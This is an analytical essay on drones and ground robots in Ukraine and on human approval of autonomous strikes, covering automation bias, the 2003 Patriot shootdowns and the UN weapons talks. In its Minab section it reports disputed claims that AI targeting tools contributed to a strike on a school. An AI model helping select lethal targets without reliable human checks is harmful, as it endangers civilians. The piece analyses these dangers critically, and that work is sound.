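In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers surrendered and Ukraine lost nobody, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). The operation seems to have happened well before the announcement, since Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine will unite with European security system* dates it to July 2025 and credits the Third Assault Brigade. 24 Kanal mentions a more recent assault near the town of Lyman in which Ukrainian troops used 28 ground robots.

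Robots can evidently take over the most dangerous part of some assaults. This does not show that one person can direct many robots, because people steered them by hand in the similar attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, as The Decoder points out. One success also doesn't show how often defenders surrender to machines, or how many robots the attackers usually lose.

Most ground robots carry supplies. Zelenskyy said ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that this meant "lives have been saved more than 22,000 times", according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky*. The claim about lives saved would be true only if every mission would otherwise have killed a soldier.

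A better estimate would require knowing how many soldiers' trips each robot replaces and how often such a trip ends in a death. The robots carry 200 to 300 kg, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), so one might replace ten soldiers carrying 25 kg each. At an invented rate of one death per 500 soldiers' trips, 22,000 missions would then have saved about 440 lives. If each robot replaced only one soldier's trip, the figure would be 44, and even that would be a good reason to use robots.

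Monthly missions have since grown from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Russian FPV drones have made it almost impossible to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so if soldiers had no robots, they would have to carry many of these loads on foot or go without them.

In the war in Ukraine, both sides' robots draw fire that might otherwise hit people. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026 (Фраза, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). The ministry expects these losses to force Russia to use more armoured vehicles and soldiers for supply runs. If that is right, robots protect soldiers only while an army can replace lost robots fast enough.

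### Evacuating the wounded

Moving one wounded soldier can take four others, a US Army officer told MeriTalk, so a robot that does the job could keep four people out of danger. But robots carry out at most 0.3% of Ukraine's medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The special operations unit Artan reported that its robots rescued 45 soldiers in the summer of 2026. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) notes that the unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many trips they made, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

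Verkkouutiset's *Hurja evakuointi robotilla, ajoi 64 kilometriä taisteluiden keskellä* (2025) describes the 2025 rescue of a wounded Ukrainian soldier who had spent 33 days in enemy-held territory. Six attempts to reach the soldier failed, and a robot was lost in each. The seventh robot hit a mine on the way in and drove 37 of its 64 km on a damaged wheel. A drone attacked it on the way back, but an armoured capsule protected the soldier inside. The robots saved the soldier's life, and a commander would probably not have sent seven teams of soldiers in their place.

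In November 2026, the US Army tested six companies' supply and evacuation robots in Hawaii. Evaluators saw that some could not cope with the terrain and that others could tip over because they carried their weight too high, which is more serious when the load is a wounded person than when it is ammunition.

Drones might also replace soldiers in defence. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that a drone could hold a front-line position in a soldier's place. In Ukraine, infantry often act as observers and leave the killing to drones, according to an officer with the call sign "Silhouette" cited by UNIAN. But the observers are still at the front, and the drones still need crews.

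### Drone crews as targets

An operator who steers a ground robot over a satellite link can sit far from the front, but FPV crews usually have to work within a few kilometres of the enemy. The average target of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces this autumn was only 3.55 km away, even counting some strikes at very long range. Aircraft watch every movement in a strip up to 30 km wide along the front, so many crews live and work under observation. An enemy can find them by locating their radio signals or following a returning drone. Specialist Russian drone units, such as Rubicon, hunt these crews.

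Robert Brovdi disclosed the Unmanned Systems Forces' own deaths for the first time in December 2026. The force lost 18 people in September, 38 in October and 26 in November, 82 in total. It claimed to have killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers over the same period. That is a ratio of more than 600 to one, but it compares Russians killed and wounded with only the force's dead. It also leaves out losses among the Ukrainian infantry who held the line in front of the drone crews.

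To compare the risk to drone crews with the risk to infantry, we need to know how many people served in the force that suffered the 82 deaths, and how many of them were in danger. To use invented staff numbers as an illustration, a force of 10,000 would have lost 0.8% of its people in three months, and a force of 40,000 would have lost 0.2%. These averages understate the risk to crews if they include support staff far from the front. If only 5,000 people in either force worked within the enemy's reach, and all the deaths were among them, their death rate would have been 1.6%. The infantry rate would have to cover the same months and the same parts of the front, and a full comparison would also include the wounded.

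Deaths can also be compared with the number of missions flown. The force flew 710,564 missions in the three months, or about 8,700 for each death. In October it flew 255,605, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). That works out at one death for every 6,700 missions, compared with one for every 10,300 in the other two months. October was therefore more dangerous per mission as well, although with so few deaths, one strike on a shelter could change a month's result.

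Deaths per mission can be a misleading measure of a pilot's risk when one pilot starts flying several drones. A pilot with five drones might fly five times as many missions in a day, so deaths per mission would fall even if a day at the launch site stayed just as dangerous for the pilot. The force would still benefit, because fewer people would be exposed for the same number of missions. If five FPV teams shrank from 20 people to eight by sharing their crews, and each person's risk stayed the same, deaths would fall by 60%.

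The risk to each person might change. The enemy would have more reason to look for the supervisor of 100 drones than for the pilot of one, because killing the supervisor would do more damage. Radio relays could let supervisors move further back, but would not help the engineers who load explosives, because those engineers have to be where the drones are.

### Accident rates

The US armed forces' most serious category of aviation accident, "Class A", covers accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft or cost at least $2.5 million. Accident rates are normally given per 100,000 flight hours so that fleets do not look more dangerous just because they fly more.

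Early drones crashed far more often than crewed aircraft. In the five financial years to 2005, the US Air Force lost 14.2 Predator drones per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes. Part of the gap may be because the Predator was new, while pilots had been flying the U-2 for decades. The Congressional Budget Office calculated a much lower long-term loss rate of 2.3 for the larger Global Hawk drone, compared with zero for the crewed P-8.

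The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's successor, averaged 7.2 Class A accidents a year from 2015 to 2021, and these destroyed nearly 4.6 aircraft a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025). If we assume for illustration that the fleet flew 300,000 hours a year, that would be 2.4 Class A accidents and 1.5 destroyed aircraft per 100,000 hours. That loss rate would be about a tenth of the early Predator's. The magazine adds that the Air Force had not updated its public MQ-9 figures since 2021, so it is hard to check whether the improvement has continued.

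Crewed accident rates also vary from year to year. The US armed forces had 54 Class A aviation accidents in 2024, the most since 2018, but 39 in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026). A comparison based on 2024 alone would make crewed flying look unusually dangerous.

The Class A category also counts the loss of a Reaper and a helicopter crash that kills everyone aboard as one accident each. The Reaper in the magazine's headline cost $13 million and fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came off, but nobody was aboard. In the first ten months of the 2024 budget year, US military aviation accidents killed 25 service members and civilian employees and destroyed 14 aircraft, according to PBS News' *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025).

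Suppose a drone crashes five times per 100,000 hours and a crewed aircraft with two people aboard crashes once. The drone is still safer for crews because nobody is aboard. It also spares rescuers from having to recover a downed crew, which can take a large operation, as the one over Iran showed. But the extra crashes put people who live under the flight path at greater risk. If the drones also fly twice as many hours, as US surveillance drones do, they crash ten times for every crash of a crewed aircraft.

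These rates don't apply to the small drones that one person might control by the hundred. A $500 drone costs too little for its crash to count as a Class A accident unless it seriously hurts someone or damages something expensive. A safety record for these drones would have to count injuries to crews and bystanders, including those from explosives that go off during loading.

### Drone boats and crowded launches

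An uncrewed vehicle can injure people who work near it. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it, then vaulted over its deck. That collision damaged only the boats. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. The captain survived, but the accident could have killed someone. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

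Launching many machines together creates more chances for such accidents. Ten drones in one area make 45 pairs that could collide, and 100 drones make 4,950. Careful spacing can keep most of those pairs apart but takes up a lot of ground. Staff who walk among the drones to service them, as they did at Fort Campbell, would be in greater danger if the drones carried explosives.

Launching drones one at a time lowers the risk of collision, but it takes longer and may leave crews more exposed to attack. At one every three seconds, the rate claimed for China's Atlas system, launching 100 drones takes about five minutes, and the steady stream of aircraft shows the enemy where the launch site is. Several smaller sites would be harder to find and less crowded, but each would need its own staff.

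### Civilians killed and injured in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verifies civilian casualties and sorts them by weapon. The annual figures in this table come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and the half-year figures come from Інше ТВ's *ООН зафіксувало 1396 вбитих та 7978 поранених цивільних в Україну* (2026). Both sets cover short-range drones, including FPV drones but not long-range Shaheds.

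| Period | Killed | Injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 1,754 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 3,865 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 | 1,729 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 2,855 |

The total more than doubled in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 65% higher than a year earlier. July was the worst month of the war so far, with 111 people killed and 710 injured, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 87 people and injured 475 that month.

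*Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026) reports that these drones killed 68 people and injured 380 in October, the latest month with figures. A temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky may have contributed to the fall by reducing casualties in the Kherson region. Even excluding August, the 2026 total had reached 684 killed and 4,002 injured by the end of October, more than in all of 2025.

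Missiles and long-range drones caused more than half of civilian casualties across Ukraine in October, while short-range drones caused 19%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Near the front, short-range drones are often the leading cause.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the UN counts only cases it can verify and has little access to occupied areas. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* cites an earlier UN report that attributed 89% of the casualties from short-range drones to Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory. According to HRMMU (2026), Russia reported that 250 civilians were killed on its territory in the first half of 2026 by all types of weapons.

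### Does precision protect civilians?

Drones should arguably harm fewer civilians than other weapons. A drone pilot can watch the target until the last second and turn away if a child appears, whereas an artillery crew cannot see where a shell will land. A small drone warhead also injures fewer bystanders than a glide bomb. Because drone pilots are not in the aircraft, they are under less pressure to shoot quickly in self-defence. A large drone can circle for hours until a target moves away from a crowd, although small drones with short battery lives cannot.

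The argument assumes that the pilot wants to avoid civilians. When the pilot is targeting them, better precision makes the harm worse. Frontliner points out that the camera and steering that let a pilot hit a small moving target also make it possible to attack a single car or person. The UN found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with these drones. In December 2025, a drone hit a car carrying volunteers who were evacuating people from Kostiantynivka, killing one and injuring two. People who have fled the front line told UN monitors that drones had hunted them while they were shopping, cycling or walking their dogs.

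Even when pilots try to avoid civilians, total harm depends on both the number of strikes and the harm each one does. If precision halves the average harm per strike but the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by 50%. Drones are cheap and put few of the attacker's people at risk, so commanders have less reason to save drones for important targets. Demand for US surveillance drones grew in a similar way.

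Some critics go further and say that low risk to soldiers makes governments more willing to go to war. Leaders who expect few of their own soldiers to die may face less opposition at home and may attack instead of negotiating. Supporters can answer that this is an advantage when the cause is just, such as when it makes a government more willing to stop a massacre or help a country under attack. So the disagreement is partly about how often governments use force well. The war in Ukraine can't settle it, because Russia invaded before small drones dominated the fighting and has continued despite enormous losses of soldiers.

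The Ukrainian figures are more useful for testing whether drones replace more harmful weapons. If they did so one for one, casualties from other weapons should have fallen as drone casualties rose. From 2024 to 2025, verified casualties from short-range drones rose by 2,111. Casualties from everything except short-range drones and long-range weapons fell by 706, from 6,372 to 5,666. Even if drones caused that entire fall, it offset about a third of the increase. The fighting also intensified in 2025, which could have raised casualties from every weapon, so the figures are evidence against the idea that drones replace more harmful weapons, but not proof.

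Researchers can't tell whether each strike became more or less harmful without knowing how many strikes Russia carried out. Ukraine's count of its own strikes can't replace that number, because most of the civilians in the UN figures were victims of Russian drones. Ukraine's forces recorded nearly 2.5 times as many verified drone strikes in October 2026 as in January. UN-verified casualties rose by a factor of 1.6 from February to October, starting from the 274 in OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026). If Russian strikes grew at the same rate as Ukraine's over those months, the harm per strike would have fallen by about a third, and both arguments would be partly right. But July's casualties were three times February's, so the result depends heavily on which months are compared.

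The civilian casualty count can fall without drones becoming any safer, because residents leave the areas under attack. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) says that short-range drones made many areas near the front effectively uninhabitable in 2025. The count also omits people who died because an ambulance could not reach them.

### What the civilian figures cannot show about autonomy

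The UN sorts drones by range, not by how people control them. Most short-range drones have a pilot, so casualties rose largely while people were choosing the targets. A human pilot evidently does not guarantee that civilians are safe, but software would not necessarily protect them better. A program that detects people in video may be unable to tell a farmer from a soldier, and Russia's V2U has reportedly caused civilian casualties.

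Group control could increase harm to civilians even if people still choose every target. Where a shortage of pilots limits the number of attacks, letting each pilot run five drones could allow several times as many. Civilian harm would then grow unless the harm per strike fell by at least the same factor.

To measure the effect of autonomy, investigators would have to know whether a person or software chose the target in each attack. They can rarely tell from wreckage, and it remains uncertain for the V2U drone.

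## Human approval of strikes: the rules and how people perform

A supervisor can approve strikes one target at a time, approve a class of targets in a marked area for a set time, or approve a whole mission in advance. Broader approvals take less of the supervisor's time, but the supervisor knows less about each strike when it happens.

### What one approval can cover

Supervisors who approve each target normally see an image of it and know its location. They may misread the image, or the situation may change before impact, but each approval is for one specific object.

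An order to attack any tank in a certain valley for the next 30 minutes covers targets that nobody has seen yet. The person using a weapon to carry out such an order may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a person had drawn (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026).

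An approval's time limit matters as much as the area it covers. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 8% during a five-minute approval, 39% during a 30-minute approval and 86% during a two-hour approval. A supervisor who checked that the valley was free of civilians soon has to rely on software to recognise whatever has arrived since.

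When a person approves a whole mission, such as stopping supplies from reaching a town overnight, software also decides what kinds of objects to attack. The supervisor may learn about a strike only afterwards, or not at all if the drones have no radio link, as in the reported Ukrainian test with ten drones.

US policy distinguishes a particular group of targets from a class of targets, and diplomats at the United Nations now make a similar distinction. In September 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons said that people must have identified a "specific group of targets" themselves, according to an unofficial UN transcript. A system that picks objects from within a category counts as autonomous.

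The line is harder to apply in combat than in theory. If a supervisor approves an attack on a formation of 12 tanks and a 13th joins it, the approval doesn't cover the extra tank. The drones would have to keep track of the original 12, or stop and request further approval.

### The law of war and group orders

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to protect civilians, which includes calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

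These rules bind people and states, not machines. A supervisor who gives an order to a group of drones therefore has to make the required judgments before the drones find their targets, or remain able to make them later.

Some lawful targets are easier to identify than others. Software might learn to recognise a tank, but a wounded or surrendering soldier, who is no longer a lawful target, may look much like one who is still fighting. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that machines can interpret context as a person would, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

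Proportionality is hard to judge in advance because the military advantage changes during an attack. Suppose a supervisor approves strikes on ten supply trucks near a village. Destroying the first few might stop an enemy offensive and justify some risk to the villagers. Once eight are destroyed, the last two may matter much less, while the risk from each strike stays the same. The order could cap the number of strikes or set a minimum distance from houses, but someone has to think of those limits beforehand.

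Taking precautions is harder under jamming because the supervisor may be unable to cancel an attack. Approvals that expire sooner or cover a smaller area can partly make up for this.

### The US directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, governs autonomy in US weapons. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but it had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post.

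The Pentagon's directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, wants the Pentagon to specify when people can be taken out of the loop, especially when communications are jammed.

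The directive relies more on review than on prohibition. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in urgent cases. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, intended targets or operating environment requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, so a drone group whose supervisor picks out particular formations could avoid it. A group that searches for any tank would need the review. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against other machines are also exempt from it. A drone group could use that exemption to shoot down attacking drones without individual approvals, but not to attack the drones' pilots.

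The directive requires the supervisor's screen to show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do, report the system's status and provide a clear way to switch functions off. Operators must also be trained in the system's limits. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per person, so a force could meet these requirements and still give one approver more requests than anyone could check.

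### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much firmer limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because the organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

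The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military targets because of how they are used, and their use can change. The working paper gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service. A tank is much less likely to become civilian between the approval and the strike.

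Under these limits, a supervisor could still send a drone group to attack any tank in a valley if the attack's effects were predictable enough. A person would have to choose each soldier to be attacked, and each house or civilian truck that the enemy was using. This would be a heavy restriction in a war like Ukraine's, where many targets are soldiers. But the targets that a person would have to choose are also those for which software is most likely to lack the information needed to judge whether an attack is lawful.

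### What the 2026 talks decided

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding. The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts of a network can change roles. One drone may find the target, a computer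 elsewhere may confirm it and a second drone may attack, and different machines may do each job the next time. Nobody can then say in advance which machines make up the weapon, and unarmed scouts may need the legal review that states carry out for weapons.

The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. If so, a drone group with a setting that skips human approval would probably count as autonomous even while its supervisor approves every strike.

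The agreed text says that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, and had a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack removed. They also removed the words "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version no longer mentions explainability, traceability or ethical considerations.

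The US government accepts some of these ideas at home. Its directive requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. When the Defense Innovation Unit announced the orchestrator competition in January, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The government seems to object mainly to international obligations. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

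At the treaty's review conference of 16 to 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The conference president said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, so a binding protocol remains possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

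For now, no treaty requires a person to approve individual strikes or limits how many machines one person may supervise.

### For and against a treaty

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua reports that Ukraine, despite its reliance on drones, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol. In October, 163 states backed a call by a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, but that vote could not override the consensus rule in Geneva.

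Supporters argue that general rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September that a patchwork of national approaches could undermine the law, according to the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability. They want rules before armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons.

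Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia told the September meeting that existing law already covers these weapons, that states should choose their own methods of human control and that autonomy could reduce harm. The United States offered a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines. Turkey also opposes binding rules, while India wants further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. China called for a mandate acceptable to all and expressed support for developing rules, but Mako lists it among the powers that resist binding ones.

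The claim that existing law is enough is strongest when a person approves one visible target, because the three rules were written for such decisions. It is weaker for a group order, because two armies could accept the same rules and still disagree about whether it is lawful to approve strikes across a square kilometre for two hours. A treaty could settle such questions by limiting the area, time and type of target that an approval can cover.

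Opponents have a better argument about enforcement. A drone that waits for approval can have the same hardware as one that doesn't, so an inspector could not tell them apart by looking, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Mako therefore favours international standards for testing and accountability over a total ban that adversaries might ignore.

Supporters could leave the consensus process and write a treaty among themselves, as states did with landmines. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty but gradually reduced its stockpiles. But ThePrint notes that several European countries recently withdrew from the treaty because of Russian threats. A treaty without the main drone powers might still influence them, but it could also lose members when a war seems close. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against holding them outside the consensus process.

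### Who is responsible for an error

Suppose a supervisor approves attacks on tanks in a valley and a drone destroys a tractor. Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should be held responsible. Commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but not every mistake is a crime.

A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual intended harm, but convicting a person of a war crime normally requires proof of intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. A commander who knew that the software often confused tractors with tanks and still used it over farmland would be much easier to convict than one who had relied on good test results. If a supervisor approved 80 targets in an hour because a superior demanded it, the superior bears more of the blame.

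Investigators can establish this only from records of what the supervisor saw, how long the decision took, what confidence level the software reported and which version was running. Mako points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes violations easier to deny. Armies also need procedures that define these roles beforehand. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published draft procedures for units because formal doctrine has not yet supplied them.

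### Automation bias

Rules that require human judgment assume that people will notice when a machine is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely. People may miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or follow a wrong suggestion even though other information contradicts it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

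In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed volunteers a series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. The volunteers then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The advice was random, but when it contradicted their decision, they reversed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

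The volunteers were not soldiers, and the images disappeared so quickly that many were unsure of their first answer. Someone that unsure can reasonably listen to an adviser who seems competent. But a supervisor with a blurred video feed and a few seconds to decide is in a similar position, and may have no better way to judge the software.

Knowing a little about AI does not necessarily help people judge its advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short course that mainly shows soldiers how well a system works could therefore make them worse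 at approving strikes.

Poor checking can also be hard to notice when the software is usually right. Suppose it proposes 200 targets and 190 are correct. An approver who accepts all of them is right 95% of the time. One who catches half of the errors and rejects no correct targets is right 97.5% of the time. These rates look almost the same in a daily report, but the first approver allows ten wrongful strikes and the second allows five.

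The person approving a strike also needs information that the software lacks. If both judge the same poor image, whatever misled the software may mislead the person too. A second view from another drone, or a call to troops nearby, could improve the decision more than ten more seconds looking at the same image.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews made fatal mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq even though people could decide whether to fire. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004.

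The Patriot's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The software had mistaken the Tornado for one because its flight path matched general criteria for such missiles. The crew sent an electronic identification request but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

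The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In another incident, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

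In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. But in 30 days Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units.

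Even accurate software can give many false warnings when aircraft far outnumber missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. If it also flagged nine real missiles, almost a third of its warnings would be false. A crew that knows only that the software correctly identifies 99.99% of aircraft would trust those warnings far too much.

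The Tornado's crew might have survived if the identification equipment had worked or the Patriot battery had been properly connected, so automation bias was one cause among several. Human approval was supposed to guard against such technical failures, but it did not in this case. A supervisor of 100 drones might face similar warnings with less time to assess each one.

### The strike on the school in Minab

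The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and process targets. According to IANS's summary of Washington Post reporting, an Anthropic chatbot helped identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

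Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, Newsweek wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

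Palantir could be right that its program did not malfunction, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much. Software can work as designed and still present old information as if it were current, and a person can then approve the target without asking how old the information is.

The pace alone also doesn't show that reviews were rushed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets in parallel, and planners may have prepared some of them before the war. If each review took 30 minutes, about 21 people working at any one time could have reviewed them all. To tell whether anyone exercised real judgment about the school, outsiders would need to know who approved it as a target, what that person saw, the date of the images and what happened to the warnings.

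Nobody has reported that one person was supervising a drone group in Minab. The case is still relevant to group control because approving each target separately gives no protection if the target's description is out of date. The ICRC's proposal addresses the same danger by excluding buildings that are military targets only because of how they are used.

### How to make approval mean more

A force could cap the number of requests each approver receives an hour. If each check takes 30 seconds and the approver is busy no more than 70% of the time, the cap would be 84 requests, or 21 if each check takes two minutes. Requests above the cap would have to wait or go to another approver, or the drone would have to give up the target. A cap is easy to audit, but commanders would be tempted to raise it in a crisis, when the risk of error is greatest. It also would not help a crew that has one minute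 to stop what looks like an incoming missile.

Forced checks are meant to make approvers examine the evidence themselves. The software could hide its label until the approver has identified the object, or require a new image if the last one is more than a few hours old. For a building like the school in Minab, a new image might have helped more than a longer look at the file. A second approver helps most if neither can see the other's answer. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%, but if both miss the same errors, they still catch only half.

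Test requests could show whether approvers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Drone software could send 20 requests with known errors among several hundred real ones. An approver who accepts six of the 20 is missing about 30% of such errors, and the unit would learn this before it came up in an investigation. The system must make it impossible for a test approval to launch a weapon, and units may want to run these tests only in training.

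Training should include many false alarms, which the Patriot crews' training lacked. Soldiers who have seen the software mislabel a tractor with high confidence know what such an error looks like. They also need practice in questioning the software without rejecting everything it flags, since an approver who rejects half of all correct targets leaves friendly troops exposed.

The approver must be able to pause an attack without asking permission or fearing punishment for letting a target escape. Since jamming can block a pause signal, approvals that expire automatically are safer. If each approval lasts five minutes, a drone that stays out of contact loses its permission to attack, but the enemy can then stop attacks by jamming.

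## Failures that affect many machines at once

A person approving targets has some chance of catching one wrong target among many right ones. But if 200 drones share a flaw, they may all pick wrong targets within the same minute, before anyone has worked out what is happening.

### Independent and shared faults

Suppose each of 200 machines has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong object on a mission, and one machine's error doesn't make another's more likely. The machines will make an average of two errors per mission (200 × 0.01). The chance that all 200 get it right is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰), so at least one error happens on 87% of missions. Ten or more errors happen on fewer than one mission in 20,000.

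Now suppose the machines make no errors of their own but share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing on each mission. When it appears, all 200 attack the wrong objects. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads many machines at once.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per mission | 2 | 2 |
| Missions with at least one error | 87% | 1% |
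| Average errors on those missions | 2.3 | 200 |

A force would probably notice the independent errors within days and could ground the drones until engineers found the cause. With the shared fault, a force that flew one mission a day would have about an even chance of seeing no errors in the first 69 days.

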